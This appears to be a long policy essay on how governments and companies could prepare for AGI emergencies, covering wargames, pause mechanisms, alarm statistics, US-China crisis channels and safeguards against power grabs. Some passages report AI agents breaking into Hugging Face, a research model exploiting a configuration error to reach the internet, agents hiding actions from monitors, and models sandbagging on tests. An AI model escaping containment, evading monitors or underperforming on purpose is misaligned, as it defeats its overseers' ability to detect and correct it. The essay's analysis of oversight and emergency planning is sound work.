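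The officials had no agreed definition of a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one instead of responding. They relied on FlowGPT's developer to tell them how dangerous the model was. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model that anyone could download. The governments' influence over FlowGPT's developer was then of little use, and international negotiations were too slow to help.

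### What role-playing can and cannot show

An exercise is an easy way to find gaps in a plan, such as a phone number that nobody has. It can also show that two sensible responses conflict, as in the first turn of Robot Insurgency. RAND uses games to study AGI because nobody yet knows which factors will matter most, and Girven describes the aim as preparedness rather than prediction.

The exercises can't show how likely any of these crises is. RAND's researchers chose to emphasise loss of control in Robot Insurgency, so the fact that it occurred in all four runs is not evidence that it will happen. The players also didn't have to answer to voters, go without sleep or take responsibility for real deaths, so real leaders might be more cautious than they were, or might panic.

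According to RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, a common finding of RAND's research on AGI is that governments must develop tools and plans long before a crisis. RAND's exercises are weak evidence for this, because the notetakers were looking for capabilities and plans that players wished they had. People facing an imaginary disaster will nearly always want more tools. A stronger test would give some groups a prepared plan and others none, then compare their decisions. Smith and colleagues intend to move towards this by offering future players tools such as rapid attribution, or ready-made plans to criticise.

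### The case for planning

*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) describes three crises that upset US presidents' foreign policy plans. The attacks of 11 September 2001 ended George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad. The Arab uprisings drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East as he was trying to leave it. Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope of a stable relationship with Moscow that would let him concentrate on China. Chorev and Predd argue that policymakers could see many of the underlying trends in advance but mostly did not plan for the worst forms those trends could take.

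They think the same could happen with AI within this decade. Their argument does not depend on AGI being close. A government that is unsure how AI will develop has more reason to prepare for several outcomes, and some measures that seem unnecessary or impossible today may look obvious after a crisis.

This is a good argument for some planning, but the examples show only that surprises are harmful, not that plans would have led to better decisions. They also leave out the feared crises that never came, for which planning would have brought little benefit.

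*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives an earlier and more detailed version of the case. It describes three hypothetical emergencies: an AI escapes human control after its developer uses it to automate research, a foreign power steals a powerful model, and a freely downloadable model helps people make biological weapons. In the first, one generation of AI makes the company's research two to three times as fast, and the next makes it ten times as fast. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. That is not quite the same measure, but it makes the scenario's starting point look much less remote than it did in 2024.

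Wasil and colleagues divide the government's task into detecting a threat, escalating it to senior leaders and responding to it. Each step can fail separately. Employees may notice the danger first but not know whom to tell. An official who hears about it may not understand why an AI that is good at research threatens national security. Senior leaders may understand but have no plan.

Wasil and colleagues think that in the first 48 hours of an intelligence explosion, the government should stop further development of the dangerous model, secure its weights and bring AI and national security experts together. Securing the weights is urgent because nobody can recall a stolen copy. Their ten recommendations include regular interviews with AI company staff, a hotline with trained operators, inspectors inside the companies, an emergency office, written plans with clear triggers, and drills.

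The American government has built little of this in public. Wasil and colleagues relied partly on President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to report safety tests, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose budget Ferguson puts at $10 million, less than a leading AI company pays some senior researchers. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order asking some companies to submit powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before releasing them.

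A review before release would miss the first scenario Wasil and colleagues describe, in which the danger comes from a model the company is using internally. METR's access to Anthropic is closer to the access they wanted inspectors to have, but METR is not a government agency and Anthropic gave it access voluntarily. Governments may have secret plans, so the public record could make them look less prepared than they are.

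### Three earlier crises

**11 September 2001.** Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks, drawing on powers that law enforcement agencies had already wanted. Officials also turned to Iraq, which had no part in the attacks but which some of them had hoped to confront for years. The United States invaded in 2003 and found none of the banned weapons stockpiles that its leaders had cited as a reason. The attacks had created enormous political support for action, and the government used part of it for a project designed for a different problem.

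Chorev and Predd use 11 September as an example of too little planning. The Iraq war is a warning that a crisis can also lead governments to adopt old, bad ideas, because people who already have a proposal can act while everyone else is still thinking.

Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, had spent much of his academic career studying the Great Depression. In April 2008 Treasury staff wrote an emergency plan for the banks, nicknamed "Break the Glass". It mainly proposed buying the banks' bad mortgage investments, but listed buying shares in the banks as an alternative.

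The Treasury had a written plan, but it still needed money and legal authority from Congress to carry it out. Lehman Brothers, a large investment bank, failed on 15 September. The House of Representatives rejected the rescue bill on 29 September, and it became law only on 3 October, 18 days after Lehman's failure. Having alternatives was useful, because later that month the Treasury switched from its main proposal to buying shares.

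When COVID-19 emerged, Britain's main pandemic plan was for influenza, and an official inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. In the United States, the government's first test for the virus was faulty, and emergency rules prevented many other laboratories from using their own tests until 29 February 2020. Vaccine research did much better. Scientists who had already worked on related viruses started a human trial in March, about nine weeks after researchers published the new virus's genetic sequence.

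That experience suggests that flexible tools are more useful than detailed plans. The vaccine research helped because it could be adapted to a new virus, while the influenza plan relied on assumptions about a particular disease.

Some people who work on AI policy now advise organisations to write a checklist for a "February 2020" moment, when AI suddenly becomes the most important political issue. Each organisation would choose the one to three crises it considers most likely, list exactly what it would do in each, and identify what it lacks, such as contacts among the staff who advise senior officials. It would update the list twice a year. Supporters offer encouraging but anecdotal evidence that such planning helped some organisations respond to the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

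### How long the 2026 incidents took

The Hugging Face intrusion provides a real timeline to compare with RAND's hypothetical one. OpenAI's agents broke in between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them.

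Attribution therefore took nine days from the start of the intrusion. The players in Robot Insurgency waited about a week, so the scenario's timing was realistic, at least for a case where the developer could examine its own agents' activity. Attribution could take much longer if the developer were a foreign rival or did not want to admit responsibility.

The Australian government took much longer to learn of another incident. Its Medicare portal, part of the public health insurance system, was accessed in June 2026, but the government did not receive a report until September. Even a perfect plan for the first 48 hours would not have helped, because those hours had passed long before the government knew of the incident.

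Two incidents can't establish a normal response time, and neither was a national emergency. People might report an obviously dangerous event much faster. But the Medicare case supports Wasil and colleagues' emphasis on detection, since rehearsing a response doesn't help a government that hasn't been told about the incident.

### The risks of having a plan

Britain's influenza plan shows how governments can prepare for the wrong crisis. That risk is greater for AI, because nobody has lived through the kind of crisis being planned for, but smaller for tools that would help in several crises. For example, players in Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and the European exercises all wanted governments to be able to assess AI for themselves. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026), by Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, reports ten exercises with 119 participants about a pandemic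 caused by an AI-designed virus. The participants' highest priority was more specific: better disease surveillance, which would not help trace a cyberattack.

Plans can also alarm rivals. Wasil and colleagues expect that in an intelligence explosion the United States would probably nationalise AI development. If it couldn't reach an agreement with China, it might also limit China's access to computing power. A Chinese official who saw such a plan could take it as preparation for dominance and a reason for preventive attack. Plans for hospital backup systems would not have that effect. Keeping the more threatening plans secret might avoid provoking anyone for a while, but a leak could then make them look worse, and China could not be reassured by any limits in the plans if it didn't know about them.

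Preparation can also make drastic action easier. In the power station example, having a middle option lowers the chance of a real intrusion at which officials act from 15 percent to about 4 percent, so they will respond to more false alarms. Each mistake costs $3 billion instead of $15 billion, so the lower threshold may be worthwhile for electricity. It is harder to justify if the prepared measure is an attack on another country's data centre, because that country may retaliate even if the first government soon realises its error.

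A government can reduce that danger by preparing the mild measures first and deciding in advance what evidence it would need before using the severe ones. Leaders could still ignore those conditions in a panic, but without a plan they would have no agreed conditions to restrain them. The players in Robot Insurgency went from isolating one data centre to electromagnetic weapons, even though nobody had prepared either measure.

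## Emergency measures that could be prepared in advance

A break-glass measure is a drastic action that a government or company prepares in advance and takes only in a defined emergency. The plan needs to specify what triggers the action, who has the authority to take it, how long it can last and how to return to normal. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises had many ideas for actions but didn't know who could carry them out.

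OpenAI adopted a small measure of this kind in 2026. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity, without first having to prove the danger is real. But the rule doesn't limit how long a pause may last or name who may end it, and people are likely to argue about both once a pause is costing money.

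### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose a dangerous event, such as an AI escaping its developer's control, has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year. A warning system catches 90 percent of real events, and in a year without one it has a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm. In 10,000 years there would be 100 real events, and the system would catch 90 of them. It would also raise 495 false alarms in the other 9,900 years. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15 percent, would be real.

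Better detection hardly changes this. Even if the system caught every real event, only 17 percent of alarms would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 to 1 percent would raise the figure to 48 percent. How often the system makes a judgment also matters. A 5 percent chance of a false alarm every week would mean two or three false alarms a year, and people would soon learn to ignore them.

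A government could respond to the first alarm with a mild measure, such as a two-day pause, and take drastic action only if a second check also raises an alarm. If the second check is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, two alarms in a row are right about 77 percent of the time. The yearly chance of taking drastic action by mistake falls from about 5 percent to 0.25 percent, but the government would fail to act drastically in 19 percent of real emergencies instead of 10 percent.

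If both checks tested the same model in similar ways, their errors would be correlated. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) warns in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that a model may recognise a test and deliberately underperform, which could fool both checks. The second check should therefore use other evidence, such as records of what the model did on the company's computers.

### Starting with steps that can be undone

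Since most alarms would be false, the first response should cause little disruption if nothing is wrong, but it should also prevent irreversible harm. Cutting off access to a model's weights meets both conditions, while nationalising the company meets neither very well. The company can restore access to the weights the next day, but it can't recall a stolen copy.

The table shows how the main candidates could work. The triggers and time limits are illustrations, not anyone's policy.

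| Measure | Trigger | Who orders it | First time limit | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock down a model's weights | Signs of an intruder | Company security chief | 3 days | Restore access person by person |
| Pause training or withdraw a model | Model crosses a danger threshold | Any engineer at first, then the board | 1 hour, then days | Evidence that it is safe to resume |
| Direct computing power | Attack on essential networks | President, under emergency law | 30 days | Return the chips and pay the owners |
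| Create a central AI project | Confirmed intelligence explosion | President and Congress | 1 year | Difficult once staff and secrets have moved |
| Use a crisis channel | Incident a rival could mistake for an attack | Officials on duty | None needed | None needed |
| Activate a ready-made agreement | Breach of an agreed red line | Governments that signed it | 6 months | It lapses unless they renew it |
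| Halt AI development internationally | Warnings that several governments confirm | United States, China and others | 1 year | Resume in stages, under inspection |

Responding in a series of steps takes time, which is a serious problem if the danger develops in hours. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't think anyone can rule that out. That possibility is a reason to let people take the first step immediately and without permission, but taking the last step on a single alarm would still be just as risky.

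### Locking down models and pausing work

To lock down a model, a company would disconnect the computers that store its weights, withdraw most employees' access and perhaps stop serving customers. These steps can't make up for years of weak security, and the company would first need a list of every copy of the weights and everyone who can access one.

The US government has already forced a model off the market without a published plan. In *Locked Down*, an essay on government control of AI, Leicht describes how the Trump administration imposed sweeping export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 because officials felt left out of the release. Anthropic had to negotiate at length and demonstrate the filters that made the model refuse dangerous requests. Leicht sees the controls as an overreaction. The case shows that a government can act quickly under existing law, but also that companies may not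 know in advance what would trigger such action or end it.

Hastings-Woodhouse gives the most detailed design for pausing a training run. It is for a project under US government control, though a company could use much of it. Any member of the technical staff could stop a run by telling one designated person. Senior staff would take turns in that role and would have no contact with the model during their turn, so that the model couldn't persuade them not to pause. Within an hour, whoever asked for the pause would send a written justification to the compliance and risk teams. A credible threat would be reported to the project's board and a senior government official within a few more hours.

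Toyota uses the same principle in its factories, where any worker who suspects a fault can pull a cord to stop the production line. Sabotage is a bigger risk for an AI project, since a spy could keep stopping the work. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the damage by requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour.

To resume, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that going ahead would not pose an intolerable risk. Nobody yet knows how to make a full safety case for a model much more advanced than today's, so a project that followed this rule strictly could stay paused for years. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that pauses would probably be necessary.

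News of the danger also has to reach the right people. In 1959 the US government set up CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence messages. In its first year, it cut the time these messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests adapting it for warnings about dangerous AI capabilities and rehearsing its use.

OpenAI has shown that a leading company can briefly pause parts of its AI development. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it blocked its best models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems until it had added new controls. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) on models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when the company announced these measures on 18 August. OpenAI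 estimates that its new monitoring needs about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

OpenAI paused frontier model training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

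Outsiders had little control over that decision. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several more weaknesses in a separate review. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs.

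OpenAI's eleven-day pause in September took up only about 9 percent of a four-month lead, but a six-month pause would put the company behind its rival. Anthropic had promised in its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and it changed that commitment for a similar reason in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. Voluntary pauses are therefore least dependable in a close race, when companies are most tempted to take risks.

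Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce these requests from 2 August 2026. But the powers cover models on the European market, so they would do little about a dangerous model that an American company uses only for its own research.

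### Emergency law and a central project

In the United States, the most likely legal basis for taking over computing power is the Defense Production Act of 1950. It allows the president to make companies accept contracts needed for national defence, and to control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. The government could use this power to run defensive AI during a cyberattack. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that it could also buy up so much computing power that nobody else could train a leading model. Whether the law extends that far is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

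The order would be of little use without preparation. Officials would need to know where the chips are and which work they could interrupt without disrupting services such as hospitals. They would also need software ready to run on the chips and engineers with permission to install it.

Chatham House, a policy institute in London, recommends emergency powers that start automatically under conditions set in advance. These would let a government demand data quickly and temporarily restrict AI systems, with courts and transparency rules to prevent abuse. Automatic powers save time, but in the example above 85 percent of alarms are false, so only mild powers, such as the right to demand information, should start without a human decision.

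American preparations are at an early stage. On 4 October 2026, President Trump confirmed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as head of a new AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the task force has 120 days, or until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It will review how the government learns of hacks and other AI incidents, and recommend better ways to respond under existing law.

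The force is also supposed to keep the United States ahead. The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026) quotes Clayton as saying that "the risk of not being first is high", and KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that he has also spoken against a pause. An organisation with both tasks may hesitate to recommend stopping an American project.

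In late September, the leaders of several AI companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal and external reviews of their work. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Reviews could help identify an emergency, but the reported terms don't give the government power to stop a training run.

A central project would go much further by bringing the most advanced American AI development under government control. It could pause under a single standard without letting a less careful American company take the lead. It could also protect model weights better than companies can. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should create such a project, but recommends that it plan from the start for threats of attack, stolen weights and the discovery that AI development is too dangerous to continue.

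The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) considers a national project aimed at dominance too dangerous. MIRI's *Summary* of its research on AI governance argues that such a project would race to build AI that nobody knows how to control, that other countries might sabotage the project, and that the government would struggle to measure its lead. MIRI expects that even if the United States won, the AI systems would end up with the power.

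As an emergency measure, a central project is also slow to create and hard to dissolve. Moving thousands of researchers into secure buildings could take longer than the emergency. Afterwards, the companies might have lost their best staff, and the government would still know their secrets.

### Talking to a rival in a crisis

A crisis channel gives governments a quick way to explain an incident before the other side treats it as an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks what would happen if AI agents accidentally got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. It is unclear how either government would convince the other that it had not ordered an attack.

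The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. Its purpose is to give rapid warning of serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "Super Intelligence". On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as a plan.

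Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet Global Times, reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says they agreed on "minimum guardrails", but this is a single report from a minor outlet and gives no terms. Three days before the meeting, the United States restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected.

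The line's usefulness depends largely on details that the governments have not made public. One investor quoted by The Straits Times asks whether an "incident" includes a stolen model or a market crash, and who will be at each end of the line. The officials on duty also need permission to say something useful immediately. American and Soviet operators tested their hotline every hour to make sure it would work when needed.

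If Washington said that the agents in China's power grid were out of control, Beijing might suspect a lie. The two governments could agree in advance what evidence to provide with such a warning, for example records of the agents' activity or the commands that would shut them down. They already have some shared vocabulary. CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since 2019 and published three reports on AI terms.

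### Ready-made agreements

Governments can also draft an agreement before they are willing to sign it. Chatham House gives the example of the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases used in refrigerators. The United States had led work on a full draft years earlier, so governments could move quickly when political opinion changed.

Chatham House thinks such a draft needs a fixed core, including the main obligations and how to enforce them. The rest should be separate parts that governments can choose from to suit the crisis. A rule about sharing evidence after a cyberattack, for example, should not have to wait for agreement on biological weapons. Existing institutions should be able to put the draft into effect.

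The response to the Chernobyl nuclear accident is better evidence of how quickly governments can reach an agreement in an emergency than the Kigali Amendment, because climate diplomacy moves slowly. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months later, building on guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published the year before. Five months was fast for a treaty, but would be far too slow for an intelligence explosion that takes weeks. For an agreement to be useful in that case, governments would need to sign it beforehand and leave only its activation for the crisis.

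Governments may be unwilling to sign an agreement because they don't know whether they will be ahead or behind when it takes effect. But the same uncertainty gives them some reason to accept rules that are fair to both the leader and the follower, and that reason disappears once one country is clearly ahead.

### MIRI's off switch

MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch" for AI, meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop dangerous AI development everywhere and check that it has stopped. Building it would not commit anyone to using it. A government that considers a halt unnecessary today could still want the ability to impose one later, so MIRI hopes the switch will attract more support than a halt would.

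A "warning shot", an AI disaster that convinces governments of a much greater danger, could trigger a short pause in AI development in one country or several. Governments would use the pause to arrange a lasting halt if they decided they needed one. MIRI would prefer not to rely on a warning shot, because humanity might not survive the first disaster. Many uses of AI would continue during a halt, including specialised systems for biology and medicine.

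MIRI's plan for verification relies on the chips needed for advanced AI. Few companies can make them, so governments could monitor where they go and restrict how people use them. This becomes harder as more countries learn to make chips. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a project needs, so governments would also have to limit their publication and encourage leading researchers to do safer work. Restricting research would be much more intrusive than monitoring chips, and probably much less reliable.

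### Kokotajlo's Plan A

Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project propose a slowdown instead of a complete halt. Their *AI 2040* introduces "Plan A", a scenario they recommend rather than predict, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) reports the group's estimate that something like Plan A has a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

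Plan A would:

- ban intelligence explosions driven by automated research
- make companies publish how they train their most advanced models
- let companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability
- make progress reversible if the agreement collapses.

AI development would pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems could outperform top human experts. Large numbers of these systems would then work on how to make superintelligence safe, and the pause could last as long as that work took.

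Kokotajlo says about 99 percent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare and inspect. The first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and the system would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new centre. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) gives a target of tracking 98.5 percent of chips and says the technology would take one to two years to develop.

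The most unusual part of the plan is its provision for reversing the growth in computing power if the agreement collapses. The world would have many more chips after a few years of agreement, so a new race would be much faster than the one the agreement stopped. If computing power doubled every year, there would be 32 times as much after five years. The United States and China would therefore each hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres. Alternatively, each would build its data centres where the other could destroy them without starting a world war, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

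By then, however, the data centres might be doing most of each country's work. In the scenario, only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Destroying the centres would ruin the economy, so a rival with a kill switch could use it for blackmail, and a hacker might trigger it by mistake. The switch would work best early on, before either country depended on the data centres.

### Cheating, delay and lost benefits

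If inspectors track 98.5 percent of the world's AI chips, a cheating government could hide at most 1.5 percent. Suppose a training run needs 10 percent of the world's chips for three months. With only 1.5 percent, the same run would take 20 months, or ten if algorithms became twice as efficient.

Kokotajlo expects a secret project to fall behind the open ones, which would have far more chips. That makes sense under Plan A, a slowdown in which the open projects keep improving. If they halted completely, a secret project could eventually overtake them just by continuing, so a halt needs stricter verification than a slowdown. However, publishing research under Plan A would give a secret project everyone's best methods.

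Even if the deal could be verified, the two countries would still have to agree on who benefits from it. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions the United States is least likely to make. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to China like containment. This objection is hard to answer while American leaders think they are winning. They might accept more equal terms if they came to believe, as Kokotajlo does, that their own AI was the greater danger.

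Time is another problem. Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If governments started developing verification in November 2026 and needed two years, they would finish about a month before that date and would still have to install it. On that forecast, the technical work can't wait for a treaty. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

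A long delay could also lead to more deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, a five-year delay would result in about 150 million additional deaths, or 1.8 percent of everyone alive. On that measure alone, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 1.8 percentage points. Kokotajlo thinks that people are more likely than not to lose control of AI under current conditions, so he would readily accept the delay, but someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent would reject it.

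Plan A reduces this drawback by allowing rapid growth. In the scenario, countries limit their economies to one doubling a year, which is faster than any economy has ever grown. Plan A would also reduce the danger, but Kokotajlo still puts the chance of total catastrophe under it at about 15 percent, a risk that few people would accept from any other technology.

### How emergency powers could help a faction seize control

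Measures that stop one country from dominating the world could also help a group take control of its own country. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom can refuse. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to carry out orders, and engineers have to keep communications running. A group whose AI could do these jobs would need far fewer willing people.

Kokotajlo contrasts superintelligent AI with nuclear weapons. AI could help at every stage of a struggle for power within a country, from influencing elections through subtly biased chatbots to commanding armies of robots. Nuclear weapons are of little use in such a struggle, since a president could hardly become a dictator by threatening to bomb American cities.

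A central project would control the best models, much of the computing power, and the authority to keep both secret. The president could misuse that control, as could a few managers or an engineer who had secretly trained the model to follow his or her orders. The public might not find out, because people who knew could be prosecuted for revealing classified information.

Control could also tighten gradually, with each step taken in response to a real danger. Leicht thinks this has already begun in the United States. Companies now consult officials before releasing their best models, although no law requires it. Executive Order 14409 gives the National Security Agency a central role in deciding which models concern national security. Leicht expects officials to start delaying releases once they see something alarming in a pre-release review. He thinks the resulting control could last, because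 a government could use the best AI to watch everyone else's chips and software.

False alarms add to the danger. Over 20 years, the warning system described earlier has a 64 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm, while the chance of at least one real event is 18 percent. A country is therefore more likely to activate its emergency powers by mistake than to need them. A leader who wants the powers could also invent an emergency, particularly if that leader decides whether the trigger has occurred.

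Time limits on emergency powers help only if the powers end by default. In the United States, a president can extend a national emergency each year by giving notice, and Congress usually needs a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto and end it. Presidents have extended the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 for more than 45 years. Emergency powers over AI would be safer if they expired on a fixed date unless the legislature voted to extend them.

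Even that fails once a government controls the legislature. In March 1933, the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws on its own for four years. The government then banned every party except the Nazis, and in 1937 the parliament renewed the law.

Several proposed safeguards would divide control of a central AI project before a crisis. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to create a civilian board of technical experts with legal authority over the project. The president could order an immediate halt, but the project would need the board's approval to resume. Training a new model or giving a model more access would require a supermajority. A separate audit team would monitor the managers, and staff could challenge a decision anonymously through a representative. Hastings-Woodhouse would also protect whistleblowers who reasonably believe that speaking out makes a catastrophe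 less likely, because existing law requires evidence of a "substantial and specific danger".

Giving someone the power to stop AI is generally safer than giving them the power to use it, but a selective halt can create a monopoly. If a government shut down every private AI project and kept its own running, it would have the only advanced AI in the country. Emergency halts should therefore apply to the government's models too, and the inspectors who check this should not answer to the people running those models.

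Leicht's safeguards are meant to keep knowledge and authority outside the intelligence agencies. He wants civilian agencies to stay involved and Congress to pass a basic law now, because legislatures that act during a crisis tend to give more power to the executive. He also suggests an incident investigator that can demand evidence but can't regulate, like the body that investigates American air accidents. Independent evaluators could offer the government expertise it would otherwise try to build in secret. Kokotajlo would go further and require developers to publish the values they train into their models, so outsiders could look for hidden loyalties.

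None of this would stop a government that was willing to ignore the courts and no longer needed anyone's cooperation, so the safeguards have to be in place while soldiers, officials and engineers can still refuse. Timing also matters internationally. MIRI thinks a global halt is much more likely to lead to permanent authoritarian rule if one country has already gained a decisive advantage through a national project. If several countries built the off switch together beforehand, none would control it alone.

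## Preparations worth making whichever forecast is right

Besides planning for the days after an alarm, governments have to decide what to build in the years before one, when nobody knows whether AI will give anyone a decisive strategic advantage. Better forecasts may not arrive in time to help. Members of an expert panel in the Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) noted that estimates of the time until AGI still vary widely but have become shorter, and took this as a reason to plan early.

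A no-regret measure is a preparation worth making whether or not AI gives one actor a decisive advantage. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six broad strategies and recommends several no-regret steps as the foundation for any of them. Few measures fully meet this definition, but some come close.

### Choosing without knowing the odds

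Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice available in the same circumstances. Suppose the United States can race for the lead, threaten to sabotage its rivals' projects, make itself resilient to AI-assisted attacks and accidents, or negotiate a halt. It can also hedge by building resilience now, developing the inspections a halt would need, and switching to a halt if a lead starts to look decisive.

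The regrets in this table are invented, and lower is better. The last three columns are averages that depend on the chance that the first mover's lead is decisive.

| Strategy | Regret if decisive | Regret if not | Average at 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 30 | 20 | 22 | 25 | 28 |
| Threaten sabotage | 20 | 40 | 36 | 30 | 24 |
| Resilience | 40 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 32 |
| Negotiated halt | 0 | 50 | 40 | 25 | 10 |
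| Hedge | 20 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 18 |

Resilience is a poor strategy if the lead is decisive, because stronger power grids and hospitals won't stop a rival that can dominate everyone. If the lead isn't decisive, a country that halts gives up years of benefits to prevent something that would never have happened. Racing is only moderately good even if the lead is decisive, since the United States could lose the race, provoke an attack or lose control of its AI.

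With these numbers, resilience is best if the chance of a decisive lead is below one third, the hedge is best between one third and two thirds, and a halt is best above that. In hindsight, the hedge always falls short of the best strategy, by 10 points in one world and 20 in the other, but its worst result is better than any other strategy's.

Changing one number can change the advice. Someone who was sure the United States would win a race and keep control of its AI might lower the regret for racing in the decisive case from 30 to zero. Racing would then be the best choice at both 50 and 80 percent.

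The halt's score also leaves out the risk of cheating. Suppose that being cheated would lower the score by 80 points when the lead is decisive. If the chance of a decisive lead is 80 percent, a halt is worse than threatening sabotage when the chance of cheating is above about 22 percent. Reliable inspections could therefore be very valuable to a government that expects AI to be decisive.

The table also holds rivals' behaviour fixed, although rivals will respond to whatever the United States does. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the United States and China as players in a game. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in the one-round version the two countries sabotage each other.

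### RAND's AGI Rideout strategy

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) develops the case for resilience. To "ride out" a nuclear attack is to absorb it before responding, which a government can risk only if it trusts its second-strike capability. Mazarr points out that mutual assured AI malfunction reverses this Cold War logic by making peace depend on each side being ready to strike first.

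Frelinger and Mueller want to make the American AI industry harder to cripple, so that a rival gains less by attacking it. They also want the United States to develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons as these appear, so that rivals are less tempted to use them.

Mueller had already set out three ways to prevent attacks on AI projects, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A country can make attacks unlikely to succeed, threaten to retaliate, or offer rivals something that makes peace more attractive. Retaliation is difficult if the attack is a secret cyberattack or an assassination, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Protection works even against an unknown attacker, so Rideout has good reason to rely on it.

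*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned online review of the RAND paper, describes the measures in more detail. The United States would harden its AI infrastructure, spread it over more sites, build spare capacity and protect important staff. A new National Intelligence Center for AI would watch for dangerous military uses of AI, and a Strategic AI Response Agency would develop countermeasures.

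Rideout is not a plan to race, because according to the review, racing pays off only if the United States reaches AGI first, gains the benefits quickly, keeps them for a long time, avoids a preventive attack and can manage the disruption at home. If each of these five conditions had an independent 80 percent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold would be only about one in three. Rideout doesn't restrict AI either, since Frelinger and Mueller want to avoid disrupting American technological progress.

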